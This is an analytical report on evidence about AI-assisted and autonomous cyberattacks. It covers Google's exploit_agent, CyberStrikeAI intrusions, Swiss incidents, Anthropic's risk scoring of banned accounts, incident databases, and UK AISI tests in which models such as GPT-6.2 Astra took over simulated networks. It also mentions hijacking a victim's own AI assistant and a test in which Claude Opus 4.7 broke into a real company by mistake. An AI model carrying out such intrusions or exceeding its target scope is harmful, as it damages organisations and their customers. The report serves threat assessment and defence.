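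Google added that attackers had not yet automated everything, but news reports differ on which kind of attack it had not seen. SiliconANGLE wrote that Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider reported the narrower claim that Google had seen no attacks in which AI found an unknown flaw and exploited it without human help. The difference matters for judging how much had changed two months later.

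### What exploit_agent did without a person

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described exploit_agent, a system that takes advantage of the delay between the release of a security update and its installation. Once an update is released, anyone can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw it fixed, and attackers have long done this by hand.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that continuously turned updates for popular web applications into attacks. For each update, the system looked for the flaw being fixed, wrote an attack and ran it, using several frontier models as well as models on the attacker's own machines. An update narrows the search because it points to the code that changed, so Google expects some attackers to find this method more efficient than looking for zero-days.

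*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes Google's claim that attackers had used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Otto's own summary went further, describing an attack that AI had run from start to finish with no human involved. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, listed fewer steps in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026): finding the flaw, writing the attack and using it to get in. These steps cover initial access and part of resource development in the table of stages for Brackwell.

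The server that held exploit_agent also contained scripts for use after a break-in. They could explore a network, guess passwords and install web shells, which are small programs for controlling a web server remotely. One script removed web shells that rival attackers had left. The description "fully automated" doesn't cover these scripts, and a person may have run them all by hand.

A person probably chose the targets as well, either by giving the agents a list or by telling them where to look. Data from victims suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. If the system had attacked every site that hadn't installed an update, its victims should have been spread across all the countries where the software was popular. The concentration could have another cause, such as a program that French publishers favour, but that is less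 likely.

It is also unclear how often exploit_agent worked. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that the system went from a security update to an "attempted break-in". Vanderlee's description implies that exploit_agent succeeded at least once. The server held data stolen from victims, but the operator could have used other methods to steal it.

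Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, and that some AI-written attacks failed. After the makers of PHP, a language used for many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. According to Otto, most didn't work and had probably come from AI.

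If Google's account is right, AI was the primary actor in the break-ins, but not in the whole attack. exploit_agent was probably not the first to do this. Anthropic had already reported in September that GTG-50020 ran a platform that found and exploited flaws without supervision. The DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 described also launched attacks by itself in May, apparently without success. Vanderlee claimed only that this was the first example Google had identified. Because exploit_agent attacked flaws that the makers had already fixed, it doesn't contradict the narrower version of Google's September statement, which concerned unknown flaws.

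The evidence that Russian speakers were involved is a set of Russian comments in the code, including an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". The developer and the operator may have been different people, and anyone can have a model write comments in Russian. Google didn't name a group or a government.

The exploitation of PaperCut, a company's software for managing office printers, provides better evidence of AI-assisted attacks on a large scale. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in the software in late August 2026. After the flaws became public, the security company Huntress and other researchers used models to produce working attacks within a day. Riley reports that a campaign tracked by the security company GreyNoise four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations, probably with attacks that models had helped to write. At one organisation,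 the attacker gained control of the whole network within minutes.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes an investigation that began with suspicious activity involving a victim's PaperCut server and led to an open folder containing the attackers' tools, research and target lists. This trail connected the AI-assisted work to a real incident, which is difficult when investigators only have the attackers' server. The campaign may be the one that GreyNoise tracked. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that AI had mainly reduced the human effort needed to attack hundreds of systems, and had not produced a new technique.

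### CyberStrikeAI in Japan and at an internet provider

CyberStrikeAI is a free platform that uses AI agents to test a network's security, and attackers have used it without the network owner's permission. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan, and found that AI had a different role on each (The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026)).

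One attacker ran CyberStrikeAI with 44 agents that divided the work, from reconnaissance to theft and reporting. In a short period in October 2026, the agents checked whether weaknesses were real at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The platform wrote a report on each organisation in the same format. TrendAI didn't claim that all of them were breached.

Another attacker led a 24-day campaign personally and used a model to speed up planning and programming. This attacker broke into a digital map server that still had its default password and stole property records, Windows passwords and emails. A third, experienced attacker seems to have used AI only to write tools for at least six campaigns between January and October. As with the DeepSeek agent, the clearest theft did not come from the most autonomous operation. Three servers are too few to establish a pattern, especially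 since TrendAI could study only attackers who had left their servers open.

Microsoft later connected CyberStrikeAI to a much faster attack, on an unnamed internet provider. It published its findings on 1 December in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026). About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, the intruder was searching customer records containing names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, they had placed web shells on three more servers.

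The changes of approach are stronger evidence than the speed. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes how the intruder tried different accounts and settings after failed logins, and repaired a tool that couldn't read some of the addresses it found. When the servers couldn't connect directly to the outside, the intruder built a route through another server within minutes. It did this while also stealing data and spreading, which one person would struggle to do but a practised team could manage.

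Microsoft suspected that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI because the breached servers had contacted an internet address that also hosted the platform's control page. It acknowledged that this didn't show how the attacker and the AI had divided the work. The control page makes it likely that AI took part, and the quick adjustments suggest that the AI chose some of the steps, but the attacker could still have directed the important ones.

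Microsoft saw the same habits in seven more intrusions, at organisations including a government body, a national rail operator and two universities, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Investigators often take shared habits as a sign of a single group, but this is riskier when attackers use the same free platform, because unrelated people may leave very similar traces.

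ThreatBook, a security company that had acquired CyberStrikeAI two months earlier, discontinued the tool in late November because of the misuse. That won't affect copies attackers already have. By then the provider's attacker had begun moving to ARTEX, another AI tool for security testing, under a different name.

### Five attacks in Switzerland

On 26 November 2026, Florian Schütz, who directs Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, announced the country's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of which had succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. Two of those three attacks succeeded but did not cause major disruption (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)).

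The victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that was breached has much more reason to investigate than one whose defences held. The four-out-of-five figure therefore does not measure how often AI agents succeed. An agent may have scanned hundreds of other Swiss companies without getting in or being noticed.

The count also changed within days. Two days before Schütz's interview, the agency had written in a notice that the agents had compromised the victims' systems in every case known at the time. It didn't explain the difference, but the simplest explanation is that it learned of an unsuccessful attack in between. In the notice, the agency named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of attack tools but didn't link them to the five cases. The victims are anonymous, so outsiders can't ask them how they recognised the agents.

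That same week, Italy's national incident-response team reported cases it had observed directly in which AI agents broke into many systems within hours. It warned that each of an agent's actions may look like ordinary traffic, so defenders have to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive and in what order. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, mostly through old weaknesses such as exposed passwords and faulty settings.

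Similar reports from three governments within a week are stronger evidence than a single report. But the governments may have shared information before publishing, and they used different terms. Britain's "AI-assisted" could include a person who asks a chatbot for code, while the Swiss and Italian agencies described agents that carry out attacks themselves.

### When the AI belongs to the victim

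An attacker can also turn a victim's own AI tool against it, as GTG-50020 did when it got an AI vendor's evaluation system to expose the keys stored there. Most of the usual ways of recognising AI don't work on a hijacked tool. If an intruder tricked Brackwell's booking assistant into revealing customer records, there might be no malware or strange code to examine, and the requests to Claude would come from the same app as usual. Investigators would have to notice that the assistant had looked up records no customer had reason to ask for.

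Attackers also run their own AI on victims' computing resources. Matthews reports that criminals have broken into companies' cloud accounts to do this, leaving some with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day and up to $1 million in total.

### Cases with a second source

Most news coverage of exploit_agent adds no independent confirmation, because Otto, Riley and Matthews all relied on Google's report. Mandiant's investigation of the six-hour theft isn't independent of Google either. In several other cases, a second organisation examined the malware, investigated related attacks or heard from the victims.

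| Case | Support from a second party | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Google and Ukraine's computer emergency team both reported it | How much the hackers gained by using a model |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET and Google both examined it | Whether it harmed anyone |
| May 2026 zero-day | Google worked with the tool's maker on the flaw | Whether AI found the flaw |
| Six-hour theft | None outside Google | The victims' losses and the agents' role |
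| exploit_agent | None outside Google | How many break-ins the system achieved |
| PaperCut | GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber both investigated AI-assisted attacks | Whether they saw the same campaign |
| Thai finance ministry | Thai authorities acknowledged Hunt.io's warning, but not its findings | What the agent achieved |
| CyberStrikeAI | TrendAI and Microsoft both linked it to attacks, and ThreatBook withdrew it over misuse | AI's share in each attack |
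| Swiss attacks | Victims reported them and the national agency confirmed them | Which tools the attackers used |

The second party usually confirms the malware, the flaw or the break-in, not the AI's part in it. PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest exception, because the program contains its requests to the model. An agent running on an attacker's server leaves no comparable evidence with the victim. To confirm what exploit_agent did, the operator of a French website would have to match the site's logs with the files that Google found.

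## Counts of accounts and incidents

Two collections are large enough to check whether attacks using AI are becoming more common: 832 hacking accounts that Anthropic banned and graded, and 289 published cases on the website AI Hacking Incidents. Serious cases rise steeply in both. But each collection contains only cases that someone noticed and decided to include, so the rise could reflect a change in what people notice rather than in what attackers do.

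### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with detailed records, which probably favours heavy Claude users over people who asked for one script and left. They don't give the total number of hacking accounts Anthropic banned in that year, so outsiders can't tell how selective the study was.

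For each account, Anthropic produced a summary of the activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to MITRE's catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
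| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | Claude's ability to help with the harm, and access through an API or a coding agent such as Claude Code |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Claude itself grades the user's technical skill from the requests and the tools involved. This is hard to judge because a beginner who lets an agent do everything may leave a record full of expert work.

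Security specialists traditionally multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks any of the three will fail. But suppose someone who openly wants to rob Brackwell Freight gets Claude to write working malware and hasn't used it yet. If the case scores 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, multiplying the scores gives 0 and adding them gives 60.

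Guru and colleagues chose addition so that people like this would still stand out. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work.

### A rise from low to medium risk

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Almost all of these accounts were medium risk. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* used an earlier version of the data with 793 accounts, of which Anthropic had rated fewer than 1 percent, or at most seven, as high or critical risk. The increase was therefore mainly a shift from low to medium risk, and too few accounts were rated high or critical to show whether the most dangerous attackers had become more common.

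A small change in scores can also move many accounts across a boundary. If scores were spread evenly over a 20-point band around the line between low and medium, raising every account's score by 4.5 points would produce the whole increase. The average score for the full year was 46.8. Separate averages for the two halves would show how far scores moved.

Part of the rise may come from growing use of Claude Code, which had only just appeared when the study began. Using it adds points under "vulnerability", so if more people used it in the second half, scores would have risen even if users' intentions and victims had stayed the same. However, Guru and colleagues found that people who used only the chatbot, only the API or only coding agents had similar risk scores, so the switch to Claude Code is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

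The techniques changed little. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. Searches for accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while phishing (deceptive messages) fell by 8.6 percent and attack tool development by 12 percent.

These changes fit Guru and colleagues' view that attackers were using Claude more during live operations. But they are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, so much of that rise probably came from other parts of the score. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the fall in phishing means attackers had moved on to more significant uses. But an 8.6 percent fall would still leave 914 of every 1,000 instances of phishing.

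### Malware far more often than lateral movement

Lateral movement, or spreading within a network, is where an agent's ability to adapt should be most useful. Few of the accounts used Claude for it:

| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing attack capabilities | 69% |
| Writing malware (the main part of developing capabilities) | 67.3% |
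| Collecting data from a captured computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The last row represents 54 accounts. Lateral movement made up 0.7 percent of all observations, or about 97 of the 13,873, an average of fewer than two for each of those accounts. Eighty percent of the people in the study misused Claude Code, so most had access to an agent, but they used it mainly to prepare.

Even the 54 may overstate how often Claude itself moved through a network. According to Verizon, the data combine people who had Claude write code for a technique with people who had it carry the technique out. Someone who asked for a program that could spread between computers might therefore be counted with someone whose agent was already spreading. The same problem affects the 55.9 percent figure for data collection, which includes malware that copies files whether or not anyone used it.

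However, 6.5 percent is a share of all the accounts in the study, including those that never broke into anything. If only one in ten had got inside a network, 54 accounts would be about two-thirds of those that did. The most capable attackers may also avoid Claude, and Mishcon de Reya argues that the data therefore probably understate what they do.

The 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, almost 10 points above the overall average. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. Some of that link may come from the scoring itself, because they also describe lateral movement as one of the most heavily weighted activities. When they removed their grades for technical skill to test whether these had determined the results, the ranking of the accounts barely changed. A similar test without the weight for lateral movement would make the claim more convincing.

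### Why GTG-1002 scored 100

GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese spying group, used 30 techniques and received the maximum score. That was nearly twice the median number of techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The number of techniques is not part of the score, and it is also a poor indicator of skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

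To score 100, the group needed full marks for threat (35 points), vulnerability (35) and impact (30). The threat score fits a capable group that was spying deliberately and hiding its purpose. The vulnerability score fits its use of Claude Code, and the impact score fits its breaches of government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

According to Guru and colleagues, the group's scaffolding also let Claude adapt to systems the operators had not expected, but none of the score's three parts directly measures how many steps the model chose. A spy who used Claude Code to break into the same victims, approving every command, could have scored nearly as high. The score of 100 therefore supports the claim that this was a serious attack, but adds little to the evidence that Claude directed it.

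Because GTG-1002 already has the maximum score of 100, the score is also less useful for comparing later attackers. A group that did far more damage with a far more capable model would get 100 too.

### The 289 cases on AI Hacking Incidents

The security writer Daniel Miessler built the site AI Hacking Incidents in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much attackers use AI. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced it along with a second site that tracks freely available scaffolding for attacks. Of the 154 sets of scaffolding on the second site, 14 had appeared in real attacks and 7 were linked to confirmed breaches. Miessler acknowledges that both sites have missed some cases and got others wrong.

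Each entry on *AI Hacking Incidents* is one operation that an AI developer, a security firm, a government or the press has described. The site grades the evidence that the attackers used AI:

| Grade | Cases | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | A developer, victim, government or lead investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as provider telemetry or recovered prompts |
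| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces such as the style of the code |
| Suspected | 33 | A single second-hand report, an attacker's own claim or other thin evidence |

The grades cover only whether attackers used AI, not how much the AI did, so a case can be "confirmed" even if people disagree about whether the model chose its own steps.

The yearly figures change considerably. "AI did attack work" covers cases the site classifies as autonomous or semi-autonomous, rather than those where AI assisted a person.

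| Year | Published cases | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The zero for 2024 is less informative than it looks. Judging by their names, ten of the 27 entries involve fake video or cloned voices, such as a call that imitates a chief executive, where there is no network for an agent to break into. Five more seem to share one source, OpenAI and Microsoft's joint announcement in February 2024. Even if all 27 were independent, a true share of 10 percent would produce no cases about one time in 17. Still, agents were uncommon in 2024, so one would expect a figure close to zero.

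The totals keep changing as people find older cases and publish new ones. In the newsletter, Miessler gave a slightly earlier count of 286 cases, with AI doing attack work in 78 of the 174 from 2026. The three extra cases hardly change that share.

### Could reporting bias explain the rise?

An autonomous attack makes a better story than a criminal asking a chatbot to correct some code, so security companies are more likely to investigate it and journalists are more likely to write about it. The 45 percent figure for 2026 therefore almost certainly overestimates how often AI does attack work when attackers use it.

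Suppose that cases in which AI did attack work are *k* times as likely to reach the public as cases in which it only assisted. The odds, meaning the number of cases of attack work divided by the number of cases of assistance, will then be *k* times too high:

reported odds = *k* × true odds

For example, suppose attackers used AI in 1,138 attacks in 2026, and the AI did attack work in 158 of them. If half of those 158 and a tenth of the other 980 were published (*k* = 5), the public would read about 79 and 98 cases, which are the site's actual figures for 2026. AI would then have done attack work in 45 percent of the reported cases but only 14 percent of all cases.

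| How much likelier publication is (*k*) | True share in 2025 | True share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 16% | 45% |
| 2 | 9% | 29% |
| 5 | 4% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% |

This kind of bias makes every year look worse, but it can't produce a rise unless it grows. The reported odds were 13 to 67 in 2025 and 79 to 98 in 2026, a 4.2-fold increase. If the true odds had stayed the same, *k* would have had to grow by that factor in about a year, for instance from 2 to more than 8.

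That figure is imprecise because there were only 13 cases of attack work in 2025. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 8-fold. The real uncertainty is larger because several entries can come from a single report and reflect the same company's choices.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. "Semi-autonomous" accounts for 67 of the 92 cases in which AI did attack work, and people could easily disagree about where a helpful assistant becomes a semi-autonomous agent. But the share would still have risen from 2025 to 2026 unless about 50 of the 79 cases from 2026 were actually assistance.

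There are good reasons to think that *k* has grown. By 2026, so many attackers used AI to write code that another example was hardly news, which would make cases of assistance less likely to appear. Interest in autonomous attacks also increased after GTG-1002. *AISN #84*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described a "deluge" of stories about serious cyber risks and incidents in one week of October 2026, many of them involving AI. But wider interest raises *k* only if it favours autonomous cases. If journalists covered every AI-related attack twice as often, the odds would not change.

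Autonomous attacks were new in 2025 and already extremely newsworthy. A security company was very unlikely to leave one unpublished because it seemed dull, so *k* probably started high. It is quite possible that *k* has doubled since then, but a fourfold increase would be harder to explain. If *k* had gone from 2.5 to 5, the true share would have risen from 7 to 14 percent. AI would still have done attack work in a growing share of the attacks that involved it, but the growth would be much slower than in the published figures.

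The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed control pages for ARTEX, an AI tool that Swiss authorities had warned about. About 90 percent first appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub. The researchers counted internet addresses, so one person could account for several, and some users may be testing their own networks. The count shows that a tool capable of attacks spread quickly, but it doesn't measure how many attacks people carried out with it.

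Records from attackers' own computers can reveal misuse that no AI company detected and no victim reported. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompts that Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The sample is still biased, because Talos could study only attackers whose machines it could see into, and careful attackers are less likely to be among them.

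### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, whether or not they involved AI. Most occurred from November 2024 to October 2025. Nearly a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate computer break-ins. This data could in principle show what share of breaches involved AI, but the findings on AI in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) don't include that figure.

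In Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, whether or not anyone used AI. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* misreported this figure in its headline, which said that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31 percent of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, made the same mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon was partly to blame, because its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), announced the figure with the words "in an AI world".

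That share had been 20 percent a year earlier. The increase is not clearly due to AI, because attackers would have had more unrepaired flaws to exploit even without new tools. The typical organisation had 16 flaws to repair from the US government's list of those known to be under attack, up from 11 the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of such flaws, down from 38 percent, and the median repair took 43 days, up from 32.

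Phishing is a better test of whether AI use changes outcomes. It made up 44 percent of the methods for getting into a network that the Anthropic accounts sought Claude's help with. If this help had made phishing much more successful than other methods, phishing should have started a larger share of breaches, but its share stayed at 16 percent. Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not have raised attackers' success rate against organisations, although they may have helped fraudsters who target individuals, a group the report doesn't cover.

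The number of breaches of one kind can grow while their share stays constant, if other kinds grow just as fast. The total did rise, but Verizon had also gained contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns, so the totals alone are not enough to tell how many more breaches actually took place.

Verizon also found that most people were getting Claude's help with techniques that plenty of existing software could already carry out. For each technique in the Anthropic data, it counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue that used the technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

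This method can detect rare techniques but not completely new ones, because Anthropic had matched everything to a catalogue of known techniques before Verizon saw it. Verizon also warned that rapid progress might make its conclusion obsolete before publication. Newer research had not overturned that conclusion by August 2026, when THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarised findings released around the Black Hat security conference. According to those findings, AI was making attacks faster and larger, but the methods were still familiar.

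### General AI incident databases

Two broader collections cover every kind of harm involving AI, including hacking. They are useful for finding cases, but counting their entries gives very odd results.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sometimes files a whole report as one entry in its monitor, where it counts as much as an entry about a single break-in. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) is an entry for a CrowdStrike report that covers a full year of attacks. OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) and OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026) are entries for two more CrowdStrike reports.

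The AI-written summaries can also change what a source reported. CrowdStrike found that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose by 89 percent in 2025. The OECD's entry described this as an 89 percent surge in AI-enabled attacks. But a group that uses AI may still carry out many attacks without it. If a gang made 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used a chatbot only to translate a few ransom notes, its attacks would have risen by 89 percent with almost no help from AI.

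The OECD's entry on the DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), contradicts itself. Its summary says the AI-driven attacks enabled data theft, but the explanation below it correctly says that the autonomous attacks failed and the attacker stole the data by hand. A count of harmful autonomous attacks based on the summaries would wrongly include this one.

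One entry on the AI Incident Database's *cybersecurity firms* page covers hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia in February 2024. Apparently the same activity fills five entries on Miessler's site. Both choices are defensible, since the five groups worked separately but became public together. An analyst who combined the two collections without checking for overlaps would have six entries for the same activity.

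The AI Incident Database also includes harm that nobody intended. Its *AI agent system developers* page lists a security test in which Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target. Nobody was misusing the model, so a count of misuse should exclude this case.

### AI's share of all intrusions

Even if accurate, the 45 percent would describe only attacks that involved AI. Google's Mandiant is well placed to judge how much AI matters across all intrusions, since Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of its investigations in 2025. In announcing the report, Google Cloud (2026) wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority still came from human and systemic failures. This is a judgement about causes, and a breach attributed to human failure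 may still have involved AI. For example, an AI agent may find a password that a clerk reused and use it to rob the company.

Surveys of victims can report AI misuse as a share of a fixed total. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. But victims may not know whether attackers used AI. IBM found that attackers had used phone calls and text messages in the most damaging breaches, and an employee who took such a call may not know whether the voice was real.

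The existing counts can't give a usable estimate of the share of breaches that involve AI, because one published case can involve dozens of victims, some cases were failed scams and not breaches, and most attacks that used AI never became public. The 80 published AI-related cases from 2025 would be about 0.4 percent of the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's total, and the 13 in which AI performed attack tasks would be about 0.06 percent. John Hultquist's assumption about attackers would instead put the share of intrusions with at least some AI involvement close to 100 percent.

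## Controlled tests of successive models

A rise in published cases may come from better models, more attackers or more attentive investigators. Controlled tests remove much of this uncertainty by giving successive models the same task, tools and budget. People do nothing after setting the goal, so a large difference in results must come from the models. The researchers also know which model they tested, while investigators at a breached company rarely know which one the attacker used. But researchers have to build the target themselves, and the results depend on how closely it resembles a real one.

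### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

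Each challenge tests a single skill, but the intruder at Brackwell Freight had to get through a long series of stages. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older.

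A modest gain in skill can greatly increase how often a model completes an attack. If a single failed step ended a 32-step attack, a model that succeeded at each step 90 percent of the time would finish 3 percent of its attacks, while one that succeeded 99 percent of the time would finish 72 percent. Real agents can retry a failed step, which weakens the effect, but a model may still go from never finishing to often finishing without a dramatic change in its abilities.

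AISI had made The Last Ones easy to attack. It planted a route through the network, gave the models access at the start and left the network undefended. It also didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

By May, AISI had received a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good models could show a gap at least as large as the one between the two versions about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. However, the later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Because both versions had the same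 name, an investigator who knew that an attacker had used "Mythos Preview" wouldn't know exactly how capable the model was.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next target, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted no route through it, so the models had to find a weakness that the builders had missed.

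AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. An unrelated fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
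| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 attempts about 5 percent of the time. But chance can't explain the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

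The two Astra models differ more in speed and price. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. These prices cover only model use. A real attacker would also have to prepare the operation, although one with a stolen API key would pay nothing for the model.

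According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI was struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its simulated networks before. This is better evidence that a model chose its own steps than Anthropic could offer for GTG-1002, because AISI knows that nobody helped the models.

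The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to make its public models refuse or limit help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. At Brackwell, the equivalent would be starting on the clerk's computer without having to send the deceptive email.

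Other conditions made the test harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in, such as tricking an employee. AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it, which should show how much the setup error helped.

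The jump from no successes to nothing but successes probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with different prompts or more time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gives a more gradual picture because the tasks have several levels of difficulty:

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
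|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws in real products: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Finding unknown flaws in real products: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Finding unknown flaws in real products: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Finding unknown flaws in real products: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra was at least twice as successful as Sol at every difficulty level where either model succeeded, but it failed many tasks and solved none of the hardest. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's company-wide takeover in every run doesn't mean that it can break into every system.

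### How long a task models can complete

METR's time horizons cover general software work, and several groups have applied the same method to hacking. Peters (2025) estimated in June that the best models succeeded half the time at hacking tasks that take a person six minutes, and that this length had doubled about every five months.

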